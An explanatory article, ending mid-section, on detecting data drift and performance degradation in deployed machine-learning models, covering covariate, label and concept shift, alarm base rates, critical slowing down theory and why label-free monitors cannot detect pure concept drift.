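# Detecting meaning drift and rising output variance in deployed machine-learning models, and how reliably variance signals degradation

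## What can change in a deployed model, and what a reliable alarm would be

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer derives from past examples and uses to turn new inputs into predictions. Once an organisation deploys the model, the rule usually stays fixed while the world that supplies the cases changes. Degradation is a fall in how well the deployed model does its task, judged against the correct answers, called labels. People could detect degradation by counting mistakes if labels arrived with the predictions, but in lending and medicine they often arrive much later.

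A bank's loan-scoring model reads an applicant's income, debts and payment history and outputs a probability of default. FICO scores, which are widely used in the US, rank people by how likely they are to become seriously delinquent in the 24 months after scoring, according to *Scoring and Modeling* (2024, with text from March 2007), a chapter of the FDIC's manual for bank examiners. With a window that long, the bank has to wait about two years to find out whether today's scores were any good. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay at 12 to 36 months in credit scoring and 30 to 180 days in fraud detection. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period". For applicants the bank turns down, the blind period never ends, because they have no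 loan to repay or default on, and modellers have to guess how they would have behaved.

Counting only the defaults that have happened so far makes recent loans look safer than they are. Suppose 10% of a year's mortgages will default within seven years, and 30% of those defaults have already occurred. The bank then observes a default rate of only 3%. Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026), in *Drift or Immaturity?*, measured this error on mortgage data. Classifiers trained to predict default from such provisional labels underestimated the rates for the six youngest loan years, with a median error of 59–66%. A real improvement in borrowers would look the same in the young loans' data. Collecting more data does not solve the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that common change detectors, when run on provisional labels, become more certain to single out the youngest loans as the sample grows, because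 the difference they detect is the loans' age.

Waiting for final labels can delay an alarm. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) includes a simulated mental-health classifier with an alarm that goes off when precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, drops by more than 5%. With instant labels, the alarm went off shortly after degradation began. With labels a week late, it lagged by several simulation steps of about 1.7 days each. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it did not go off before the simulation ended.

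Operators therefore watch substitutes they can compute today, such as the mix of applicants, the scores, the agreement between two models, or how often loan officers override a recommendation. The FDIC manual recommends one such substitute, benchmarking, which means comparing the model's outputs with another source's risk estimates before the outcomes are in. It adds that a difference between the two does not necessarily mean the model is in error, a caution that applies to every other substitute too.

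### Which part of the data moved

Write X for the inputs (everything the model reads about an applicant) and Y for the label (default or no default). P(X) is the mix of applicants, P(Y) is the overall default rate, and P(Y|X) is the chance of default for an applicant with given characteristics. The joint distribution of inputs and labels splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

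Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. The named kinds of shift differ in which part of the data distribution changes.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. For example, the bank advertises to younger people and gets more applicants with short credit histories, but a person with any given history is as risky as before. Operators can observe the change in P(X) directly. *CredWise* (2026) compares loan data from 2007–2016 with later years using the population stability index, a measure of how far a feature's histogram has moved. For revolving credit utilisation, roughly the share of their credit limit that borrowers are using, the index was 0.10 in 2017 and 0.33 in 2018. Lenders commonly treat anything above 0.2 as a significant shift, though Solozobov notes that this convention has no known error rates. These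 figures indicate that the applicants changed, but input histograms cannot show whether P(Y|X) changed too, and *CredWise* cautions that the drift figures do not by themselves establish degradation.

Label shift works through the other factorisation. P(Y) changes while P(X|Y), the way each class looks, stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model whose builders had 0.1% of cases positive in their data. For months it flags about 0.1% of patients, and then in January it flags 5%. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but there is more of it. How much more? If the model flags half of the patients who have pneumonia and 0.05% of those who do not, and the true rate is π, then

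share flagged = 0.5π + 0.0005(1 − π)

and a flagged share of 5% gives a π of about 10%. (The two flagging rates are illustrative.) The calculation needs no new labels, which makes label shift the friendliest case for an operator, though it is only as good as the assumption that P(X|Y) held still.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, after a large employer closes, loan applicants may default more often than last year's applicants with the same salaries and debts. The categories overlap, because label shift normally changes P(Y|X) too. Suppose 90% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. If the prevalence of pneumonia rises from 0.1% to 5%, the chance that a patient with a cough has pneumonia rises from 0.9% to 32%, even though the rate of coughing in each group stays the same.

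Concept drift can change P(Y|X) while leaving P(X) unchanged. A fixed model's output depends only on its input, so the distribution of outputs then stays the same too, as does every statistic computed from the inputs and outputs. As *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states, without labels one can detect only drift that also changes the input distribution. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions with artificial drift. A combination of label-free indicators detected every case of covariate shift and mixed drift, but no case in which only P(Y|X) had changed. This is a problem for fraud detection because fraudsters try to make their transactions look ordinary.

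### Two senses of meaning drift

Meaning drift is a change in what inputs, labels or outputs stand for while their form stays the same. People use the phrase for two different things.

The correct label for the same input can change, which is called concept drift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy, hazy pattern on chest X-rays that doctors would have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and might label COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

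A data pipeline fault can produce the same effect with no change in the world. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. When a step that matches users to their listening records fails, the system fills in zeros. A zero used to mean that somebody had stopped listening, but now it often means that the match failed. P(Y|X) has not changed for users' true activity, but the relation between *recorded* activity and the outcome has, and the model receives only the recorded value. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) also warns that a detector that tracks the error rate may not distinguish corruption from real drift. The distinction matters because an engineer should repair a broken feed, not retrain a model on it.

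The phrase can also refer to a change in the content of the model's own answers. Suppose the bank also has a language model write a short summary of each application. In March it describes a delivery driver's earnings as "irregular". In June, after the supplier has updated the model, it describes the same earnings as "steady", although nothing about the driver has changed. Either description might be better, so the change alone is not evidence of degradation. Evaluators can isolate this kind of change by giving the model the same inputs again. Otherwise, they can mistake a change in the cases for a change in the model, as in the pneumonia example, where the flagged share rose fiftyfold while the model stayed the same.

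### Five things called variance

Rising variance is a popular warning sign, and the word covers at least five quantities.

| Spread over | How to compute it | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Give the model one input several times and count how often the answers differ | No |
| Equivalent inputs | Reword or reorder the input and compare the answers | No, but someone must judge that the versions are equivalent |
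| Models | Take the share of inputs on which two models give different answers (the disagreement rate) | No |
| Time | Compare the mean or the spread of outputs from week to week | No |
| Errors | Subtract predictions from labels and measure the spread of the differences, or follow the error rate over time | Yes |

Variance across repeated runs and variance over time can change independently. A conventional credit scorecard always returns the same score for the same application, so its variance across repeated runs stays at zero, even in a recession. Its outputs may still vary widely over time because the applicants change. A language model that samples its words at random can vary from run to run even when nothing has changed. A report of rising variance therefore means little unless it specifies what the variance was measured over.

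None of the four label-free quantities takes the right answer into account. If the true default rate for some group has risen from 4% to 9% and the model outputs 4% on all ten runs, for every wording of the application, there is no spread to detect. The reason to monitor spread anyway is empirical, since independently trained models often agree on familiar data and disagree on unfamiliar data. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) builds a monitor on the related finding that it is easier to make a model contradict its own predictions on unfamiliar data. Both findings are about unfamiliarity, and how well unfamiliarity tracks error is a separate question.

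Even the spread of errors, the only quantity in the table calculated using the right answer, needs a baseline. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) borrow a distinction from factory quality control between common-cause and special-cause variation. Common-cause variation is the predictable scatter of a system that is working as specified. Their example is a hospital model that forecasts blood pressure and is expected to be within 5 mmHg of the truth 95% of the time, so occasional larger errors are normal. Special-cause variation comes from an unexpected change, such as new treatment guidelines. If 200 loans reach their two-year mark each month and the true default rate is a constant 5%, common-cause variation alone will make the monthly figure vary between about 2% and 8%.

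### The trigger as a diagnostic test

A trigger is a rule that raises an alarm when a monitored quantity crosses a threshold. Its sensitivity is the share of degradations that set it off, and its false-alarm rate is the share of healthy periods that set it off. Its detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between the start of the change and the first alarm. Lowering the threshold increases sensitivity and shortens the delay, but it also raises the false-alarm rate. Feng and colleagues describe the standard approach, which is to cap the rate of false alarms and then make the delay as short as the cap allows.

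None of these figures is the one an operator wants on a Monday morning with an alarm on the screen, which is the chance that the alarm is real. That also depends on how common degradation is. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) sets out the calculation for the surveillance of people, and it carries over unchanged. With base rate π, sensitivity s and false-alarm rate q, Bayes' rule gives

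share of alarms that are real = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

Suppose degradation begins in 2% of weeks, and the trigger catches 80% of cases and fires in 5% of good weeks. Real alarms then occur in 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016 of all weeks and false ones in 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049, so about 25% of alarms are real (0.016 / 0.065). In a year the bank would have about one degradation and two or three false alarms.

The trigger is still informative, since an alarm raises the probability of trouble from 2% to 25%, and a week without one lowers it to 0.4%. But reducing false alarms would make it more reliable than raising sensitivity would. Perfect sensitivity would increase the share of alarms that are real only to 29%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1.6% would increase it to about half.

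In practice the false-alarm rate tends to rise, because teams monitor many quantities at once. If a bank tests twelve features separately, each at 5%, and the tests are independent, at least one fires in 46% of weeks without degradation. Even if the tests caught every degradation, only about 4% of the weeks with an alarm would contain one. Loan features are correlated, so the true share would be somewhat higher. Computer security teams have had this problem for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks, and describes how repeated false alerts impair analysts' judgement.

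*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a scheme that tracks the model's losses directly, the expected detection delay depends inversely on the harm, meaning the increase in average loss. Slight degradation can therefore go undetected for much longer than severe degradation. Such a scheme also has to wait for labels, because it needs them to compute the losses. If labels take 24 months, a detector that needs only one more month of data raises its alarm 25 months after the bank began making worse loans.

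### Did something change, or did the model get worse?

Most label-free triggers test whether new data differ from a reference window, an earlier stretch of data used for comparison, but the operator wants to know whether the model is making more mistakes. *Failing Loudly* (2018), an early comparison of shift detectors, observed that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign.

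Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, show that a large shift in input data does not always lower performance. They took a model that classifies tissue images as tumour or normal, used three hospitals with the same scanner as the reference, and tested it on two hospitals with different scanners. By two common distance measures, the images from both new hospitals lay about 25 times further from the reference than its own batches did. By a third measure, the first hospital was about 130 times further and the second about 270 times. Performance, measured as AUC (the chance that a random tumour image scores higher than a random normal one), fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital and rose slightly, by 0.03 to 0.05, at the second. The model's confidence tracked performance better, falling at the first hospital and rising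 at the second. However, the 20 batches from each hospital are repeated samples of the same site, so this amounts to only two data points in favour of confidence.

Monitors can also miss real degradation. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal. Leest and colleagues say that engineers still use feature drift as a proxy for performance loss even though the two correlate only weakly. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) tests for harm directly, with an alarm that responds only when performance is significantly worse than it was in training. That method needs true labels, though they may arrive late, and the bank's difficulty began with the need for labels.

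The gap between the two questions also changes the arithmetic above. A drift test with a 5% error level fires in at most 5% of the weeks in which *nothing has shifted*, but the q in the formula is how often it fires in weeks when *the model is fine*, including those with benign shifts. Suppose 30% of the weeks when the model is fine contain a benign shift, and the test detects 80% of these shifts. Then q is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 27.5%, and the share of alarms that point to real degradation drops from one in four to about one in eighteen, even though the test still meets its 5% error level. A stricter threshold would remove most of the chance alarms, but the larger benign shifts would still trigger the test.

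## Theory: when variance should rise before failure, and when it should not

The theory of critical slowing down, which comes from the study of lakes, fish stocks and the climate, predicts that a system's variance will rise before it fails, but only under certain conditions. Whether rising variance should warn of a failing machine-learning model depends largely on whether the model meets those conditions.

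### Critical slowing down

When a ball in a bowl is jostled at random, it soon returns to the bottom if the sides are steep. If the bowl slowly flattens, the same jostling carries the ball further out, and it takes longer to come back. The tipping point comes when the bowl is flat and the ball rolls away without returning.

Near the bottom of the bowl, the ball's position X follows what mathematicians call an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process:

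dX = −λX dt + σ dB

Here λ is the rate at which the system pulls itself back, σ is the strength of the noise, and dB is a small random push. Over a short time dt, the pull removes 2λ · Var(X) · dt from the variance and the noise adds σ² dt. The two balance when

Var(X) = σ² / (2λ)

The lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between consecutive readings taken Δt apart, is exp(−λΔt). As λ falls towards zero, the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation approaches 1.

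The saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable state merges with an unstable one and both vanish, shows why λ should fall before a tipping point. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) works through its simplest form, dx/dt = u + x², where u is a slowly changing condition. While u is negative, the system has a stable state with λ = 2√(−u). Moving u from −1 to −0.01 therefore cuts λ from 2 to 0.2 and makes the variance ten times larger, just before the stable state disappears.

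Real systems can behave this way. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews experiments in which yeast cultures fluctuated more as researchers brought them close to collapse. In another experiment, researchers added a predator to one lake, kept a neighbouring lake as a control, and saw warning signals before the food web shifted. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to engineered feedback systems such as aircraft and robots. It shows that slower recovery from disturbances can reveal when unnoticed damage has weakened a control loop, even without an accurate model of the machine.

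### The same variance from a different cause

The formula for the variance contains σ as well as λ, so noise alone can raise it. With one time unit between readings:

| Case | λ | σ | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy system | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Weaker pull, tipping point nearer | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0.78 |
| Stronger noise, no tipping point near | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.37 |

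Variance quadruples in both of the lower rows, and only the autocorrelation distinguishes them. That check can also fail, because autocorrelation rises if the outside noise itself becomes more correlated from one reading to the next, even when λ does not change.

Climate researchers ran into both problems when they looked for signs that the Atlantic's overturning circulation might collapse. *Uncertainties in critical slowing down indicators of observation-based fingerprints* (2023) warns that changes in external conditions can raise variance and autocorrelation and so produce false positives. It relies mainly on a direct estimate of λ that allows for changing, correlated noise. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) computes the same quantity alongside variance and autocorrelation. *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*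 (2023) attributes apparent warning signals in ocean salinity records to the observations becoming more complete. Similarly, if a bank starts logging its model's scores from more branches, the spread of scores could change even though the model and the applicants have not.

Variance can rise more consistently in a system with no tipping point than in one approaching a tipping point. Masuda compared the two cases in simulations using Kendall's τ, a common score for trends that runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when a series rises at every step. The variance had an average τ of 0.777 in a system approaching a tipping point and 0.873 in a system that had no tipping point but whose noise grew.

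Masuda's remedy is to test the shape of the rise. Near a tipping point at u_c, variance should accelerate along the curve a(u_c − u)^(−γ) + b. The method fits both this curve and a straight line to the variances as they come in, and it raises an alarm when the curve fits much better three times in a row. Over 100 runs of each simulated system, it detected 93% to 100% of approaching tipping points. It raised no alarms in 100 runs of each of two systems without a tipping point, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. In one of those two systems, variance grew in a straight line, which is the alternative the method tests against, so noise that grew at an accelerating pace would be a harder test.

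The method was much worse at predicting when the tipping point would come. Depending on the system, between 21% and 91% of its estimates missed by no more than a tenth of the distance from the starting condition to the tipping point. It also needs about 100 readings at each value of a steadily changing condition. Masuda did not test the method on empirical data because there is still little experimental evidence that variance diverges near tipping points.

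Evidence from real systems is mixed. In *Learning from the past*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2024) examined twelve historical transitions: seven episodes in which parts of the Mediterranean lost their oxygen, the ends of two ice ages, and three sharp changes in building activity among the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest. Variance rose before nine of them and autocorrelation before seven. If each indicator had been equally likely to rise or fall, and the cases were independent, nine or more rises would occur about 7% of the time and seven or more about 39%. The result for variance is therefore suggestive, but the result for autocorrelation is close to what chance would produce.

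In a laboratory experiment, *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (Pavithran and Sujith, 2021) found that autocorrelation gave earlier warning than variance. Pavithran and Sujith heated a wire mesh inside a duct of flowing air until the air began to oscillate violently. Autocorrelation rose well before the oscillation began, while variance rose sharply only as it was starting. The warning time also shrank as they raised the heater's voltage faster. It was proportional to the rate to the power −0.76, so doubling the rate shortened it by about 40%. They conclude that for fast changes, the warning may be too short to act on.

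### Collapses that variance does not announce

Variance can also fall before a collapse. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) describes a ball in a bowl that keeps its depth but becomes narrower. The steeper sides push the ball back harder, so it makes shorter excursions, and both variance and autocorrelation fall. But the rim is also closer, so a random push is more likely to send the ball over it. The paper simulates a population that has a shrinking territory and dies out below a certain size. Across 5,000 runs, both indicators dropped by more than half as the danger grew, and every population had collapsed by time 871. Someone relying only on the theory of critical slowing down would have concluded that the population was becoming safer.

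Boettiger, Ross and Hastings collect further exceptions. In one model of predators and prey, variance decreases before the prey die out while autocorrelation increases, so the two standard indicators give opposite signals. In a model food chain, the top predator goes extinct after a small increase in environmental noise, with no earlier change in any species' variance. In a third model, with juveniles, adults and predators, warning signs appear only among the juveniles, and only if the random disturbances affect the juveniles in particular. A large external shock can also push a system into a different state without warning. False alarms occur too, since variance and autocorrelation can both rise during a smooth change with no tipping point.

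They conclude that an indicator's direction means little without knowing what kind of system it comes from. Titus and colleagues largely agree, and add that a system that is slowing down and speeding up at the same time may show no trend.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Some collapses happen by chance. A long run of random shocks in one direction can push a system out of a stable state even though the state has not become less stable. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) examines how such collapses look when they are studied afterwards.

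One paper simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a threshold, and held every parameter constant so that the system was not approaching a tipping point. Even so, 266 populations died out by chance (the paper gives the total number of runs as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another). Rising variance and rising autocorrelation were more common in the data leading up to these collapses than in the simulations as a whole.

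This happens because the populations were selected for having collapsed. A population that crosses the threshold must get there through an unusually long excursion, which produces high variance and high autocorrelation in the window that contains it. Boettiger and Hastings argue that the eventual collapse does not make the signal right, because collapse was still unlikely at the time of the forecast. The system was being pulled strongly back towards its stable state, and most excursions of that kind end in recovery. A study that looks only at collapses leaves those recoveries out.

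The prosecutor's fallacy gets its name from the courts. In a 1968 California case, an expert put the chance that a random person would match the culprit's description at less than one in 12 million. The lower court treated this figure, which is the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent, as the probability that the defendant was innocent given the evidence. In a large enough city, several innocent people may match. The corresponding mistake with early warnings is to find that variance usually rose before failures and infer that failure usually follows a rise in variance.

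Reviews of failed models are open to the same mistake. Suppose a company examines the ten models that failed last year and finds that output variance rose beforehand in eight. If variance also rose in 30% of the 490 models that did not fail, then 147 healthy models gave the same signal, and only 8 of the 155 rises, about 5%, preceded a failure. These numbers are invented, but a company that reviews only its failed models cannot rule them out. The count of eight may also be inflated in the way Boettiger and Hastings describe, if people declared each failure at the end of a chance excursion.

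The solution is to use comparison cases. Boettiger and Hastings recommend experiments with replicates, and Ma and colleagues tested their indicators on quiet stretches of each record as well as on the stretches before transitions. Fitting an explicit model of an approaching tipping point also helped. It gave no false signals in the 266 simulated collapses, although Boettiger and Hastings do not claim that it never would.

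### A fixed model has nothing to pull it back

Critical slowing down requires a state that carries over from one moment to the next, a force that returns this state to equilibrium, and a gradual weakening of that force. A credit model with frozen parameters has none of these. Its score for one applicant does not affect its score for the next, and nothing pulls an unusual score back towards the average.

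Because the model f is fixed, a lasting rise in the variance of its scores over time, Var(f(X)), has to come from the applicants, like the stronger noise in the table. The autocorrelation of the scores also comes from the applicants. If an advertising campaign brings in similar people for several weeks running, the average score will be similar from week to week, and the system will seem to have acquired a memory.

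This argument is an inference from the equations. None of the tipping-point studies above tested critical slowing down on the outputs of a fixed, deployed machine-learning model. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) comes closest, describing how a training run can linger near a saddle point, or near the remains of an equilibrium that has just vanished, and then move on quickly. During training the parameters change at every step, so their movement can slow down, but in a fixed, deployed model they no longer change.

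The wider system around a model may well have a restoring force. Suppose a bank corrects its model every month using fresh labels, and each correction removes a share k of the existing error while new random error of variance σ² arrives. The error then settles at a variance of σ²/(1 − (1 − k)²), with a month-to-month autocorrelation of 1 − k. If labels or staff become scarcer and k drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the variance rises from 1.3σ² to 5.3σ² and the autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.9. This pattern, known as critical slowing down, would be worth looking for, but the bank needs labels to measure the errors, and the pattern would indicate that the correction process is weakening.

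Systems that retrain on their own outputs also have memory, and the available theory and experiments mostly suggest that their variance *falls*. *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (2025) reports repeatedly training an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs images, on generated images until it collapsed. The variance of its output pixels was then close to zero, and its reconstruction accuracy was 10%, the level of chance. The change was sharp, and an alarm set for rising variance would never have gone off.

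*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024) proves a similar result for prediction errors. Under certain conditions, the distribution of a retrained system's errors shrinks to a single point at zero. For example, suppose a model estimates house prices, sellers set their prices by its estimates, and the company retrains it on the resulting sales. The model will seem to become more accurate each year because the sale prices increasingly reflect its own estimates.

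*Entropy Collapse* (2025) argues that the self-feeding systems it models collapse abruptly, with no critical slowing down beforehand, but accepts that critical slowing down remains valid for other systems. Still, for a model that learns from its own output, a steady loss of variety is a more plausible warning than a gain.

### Consistently wrong

There is another reason to expect variance to matter, and it does not involve tipping points. Suppose a model's output ŷ varies between repeated runs on the same input. Let h be the true average answer for that input, and let the observed answer y scatter around h for reasons no model could predict. The expected squared error then splits into three parts:

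E[(y − ŷ)²] = noise + bias² + variance

The noise is the scatter of y around h, the bias is the difference between the model's average output and h, and the variance is the spread of ŷ around its own average. (The cross terms vanish because each deviation averages to zero and the randomness in the runs is independent of the noise in y.) Statisticians traditionally apply this formula to a model hypothetically retrained on different data. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of it to repeated runs of one fixed language model, which is the case that matters to an operator.

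If the bias stays the same, every unit of extra variance adds a unit of expected error. So an increase in run-to-run variance by itself harms anyone who uses a single run and needs one right answer. A supplier could cause this by making a model's sampling more random.

Bias can grow while variance stays the same. For example, a language model might estimate a driver's monthly income from bank statements. Over many runs, its answers average £2,000, which is correct, with a standard deviation of £50. Then the bank redefines income as what remains after fuel costs, and nobody updates the model's instructions. The correct answer is now £1,600. The model's answers still have a mean of £2,000 and a variance of 2,500, but the mean squared error has risen from 2,500 to 162,500, and the typical error from £50 to about £400. Averaging a hundred runs would almost eliminate the variance but would not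 reduce the £400 bias.

Hägele and colleagues study how models fail by measuring the share of their error that comes from variance, which they call error-incoherence. A share of zero means the model errs in the same way every time. This measure would make a poor alarm for degradation. To show why, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, ran made-up answers through the published code. Picking the right option in eight of nine runs scored 1.000, the maximum, while picking the same wrong option in eight of nine runs scored 0.125. The share would therefore drop as a model went from nearly always right to nearly always wrong.

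Raw variance avoids that problem because it is the same for both models, but that also means it cannot distinguish them. Graham and colleagues add that a sound model may give varying answers because the question has several reasonable readings or because the model has no preference between the options. High variance therefore need not indicate error, and any amount of error can occur when variance is low.

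Two other kinds of spread can't be measured from the runs of one model alone. The spread of a model's errors may grow as it ages, and separately trained models may start to disagree, though models that share a bias will give the same wrong answer.

### How precisely can variance be measured?

Even when variance does respond to a problem, operators have only an estimate of it. If n independent readings come from a normal distribution, the standard error of the estimated variance, as a fraction of the true value, is

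√(2 / (n − 1))

For independent, normally distributed readings, the standard error of a variance estimate is about 20% of the true variance with 50 readings, 10% with 200 and 5% with 800. A monitor that compares this month's variance with a reference month's has sampling error in both estimates. With 50 readings in each month, the ratio of the two estimates must exceed about 1.6 to trigger a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. This test would detect a true doubling of the variance about 80% of the time. Detecting a 10% rise equally often would take roughly 2,700 readings in each month.

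Model outputs are often not normally distributed, which usually makes their variance harder to estimate. Predicted default rates, for instance, tend to bunch near zero with a long tail of high values. For an exponential distribution, which has that shape, the standard error of the variance estimate at 50 readings is 40%, double that for a normal distribution, because a few extreme values largely determine the estimate.

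Correlated readings also carry less information, which matters for critical slowing down because autocorrelation rises as the tipping point approaches, from 0.37 to 0.78 in the table's example. In the healthy system, 50 readings carry about as much information about the variance as 38 independent ones. Near the tipping point, where the theory predicts that variance should be most informative, 50 readings carry only as much as about 12 independent ones, and the standard error of the variance estimate rises above 40%.

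It is easier to collect enough samples from a language model, because the operator can run it again on the same question. Hägele and colleagues generally took at least 30 samples per question. For normal data, the variance estimated from 30 samples has a standard error of about 26% on any one question, but averaging over many questions reduces it. But a team that records one average score a week needs almost a year to collect 50 scores, and by then the conditions it wanted to measure may have changed.

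### Why concept drift can be invisible

More data would eventually fix sampling error, but it would not solve the problem that concept drift can leave every label-free signal unchanged, which can be proved in a few lines.

Let the inputs X₁, …, Xₙ have some joint distribution, and let the model produce each output Ŷᵢ from Xᵢ by a fixed rule, which may include random sampling. Suppose that P(Y|X) changes while the distribution of the inputs and the model's rule do not. A label-free monitor computes some statistic T from the inputs and outputs alone. The probability of any particular record of inputs and outputs is

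P(x₁, …, xₙ) · P(ŷ₁|x₁) · … · P(ŷₙ|xₙ)

P(Y|X) does not appear in this expression, so the record has the same distribution before and after the drift, and so does T, whatever T is.

An alarm based on T therefore fires exactly as often after the drift as before it. If it has a 5% false-alarm rate, it catches 5% of such drifts, which is no better than chance. This applies to the mean and variance of the scores, the model's confidence, the spread over repeated runs, the answers to reworded inputs, and the disagreement among any number of fixed models, since all of these are computed from the inputs and the models' outputs. A larger sample does not help, because the quantity being estimated has not changed.

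Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, states the limit in a more general form, for monitors that pool a model's uncertainty over many predictions. It rests on the total variation distance δ, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. For any alarm,

sensitivity − false-alarm rate ≤ δ

where δ compares the monitored records before and after the change. If the change in the inputs gives a δ of 0.1, an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate can catch at most 15% of cases, however clever its design. Sanderink also points out that it is the *joint* distribution of the inputs that has to stay the same. If each input looks as it did before but the inputs have become more correlated with one another, a monitor may still pick that up.

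Experiments agree with the proof. Sanderink pooled uncertainty scores over 10,000 images at a time. The pooled score separated shifted batches from normal ones with an AUC of 0.955 when the images were corrupted, but the AUC was exactly 0.500, which is chance, when only the labels were changed. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* ran a similar check on 1.37 million consumer loans spanning 11 years. Artificial drift in P(Y|X) alone did not change the score, feature, entropy or confidence monitors at all in any time window. Both results follow from the experimental setup, since the inputs were unchanged and the monitors depend only on them, but they demonstrate that working software misses this kind of drift.

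In practice, P(Y|X) seldom changes alone. When a large employer closes, for example, the mix of loan applicants probably changes as well as their risk, and a monitor can detect the change in the mix. But the size of that change may not match the size of the harm.

The operator also cannot work out the harm from the inputs afterwards, unless some assumption connects the two. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data can be identified without labels only if the assumptions about the shift determine the new P(Y|X). The earlier example illustrates the difficulty. As before, 90% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does, but now 10% of a clinic's patients have pneumonia. A model that flags everyone who coughs will flag 18% of patients and be wrong about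 10% of all patients.

One winter the share of patients who cough rises to 34%. If the cause is an outbreak and the symptoms of pneumonia haven't changed (label shift), 30% of patients now have pneumonia and the model still misdiagnoses 10% of all patients. If instead other clinics have started to refer their coughing patients, and a cough indicates pneumonia as often as before (covariate shift), the model now misdiagnoses about 18%. The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases, so a method gives the right error rate only if it assumes the right kind of shift, and is otherwise off by a factor of nearly two. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that more unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of the input distribution without revealing which mechanism produced the labels.

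A monitor that reduces each case to a single score also misses any shift that leaves the distribution of that score unchanged, however much the inputs change. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs such a case for conformal test martingales, which are running tests of whether new examples still resemble the old ones. The score is the probability density of the observed label given the input, and a massive shift goes undetected even though the monitor uses labels. The input and label are jointly normal in this example, and the undetected shifts are those in which the average label moves by exactly as much as the old relation to the input predicts, so P(Y|X) is unchanged and the predictions remain good.

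The blind spot can also be harmful. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) constructs a distribution of handwritten letters whose scores match those of the handwritten digits on which a monitor was built. The tests did not detect the switch. A digit classifier has no correct answer for a letter, so such a monitor could report normal operation while every output was meaningless. A monitor using a different score would detect this shift but miss others.

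The only way around the proof is to use information that depends on Y, though complete labels are not always necessary. Sanderink's main case is a model that ranks up to 100 AI-related US stocks by their expected returns over the following weeks. Pooled uncertainty scores separated the model's bad days from its good ones with an AUC of only about 0.55. A monitor that used returns from partway through the forecast period reached 0.796 on a related test, detecting breaks in the model's performance. This evidence comes from simulated trading on historical data in a single group of stocks, but it fits the theory, because partial returns carry information about the outcome that the inputs lack. For the same reason, the proof does not cover early loan defaults, customer complaints or corrections from a reviewer who knows something the model does not.

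## Experiments on drift detectors: false alarms and misses on controlled data

Most drift detectors either compare the inputs of recent cases with those in a reference window, which requires no labels, or track the model's errors case by case, which requires a label for each case. Researchers usually test both kinds on data in which they have planted a change, because they then know which alarms are correct. In the experiments below, a false alarm is one raised when no data had changed. This is a weaker test than counting any alarm raised when the model had not degraded.

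### Detectors that compare inputs

The population stability index (PSI) divides a feature's range into bins, usually ten that each hold a tenth of the reference data. If eᵢ is the share of reference cases in bin i and aᵢ is the share of new cases, then

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

If the share of applicants in one bin doubles from 10% to 20% and the other nine shrink equally, the index is 0.08, well below the usual alarm threshold of 0.2.

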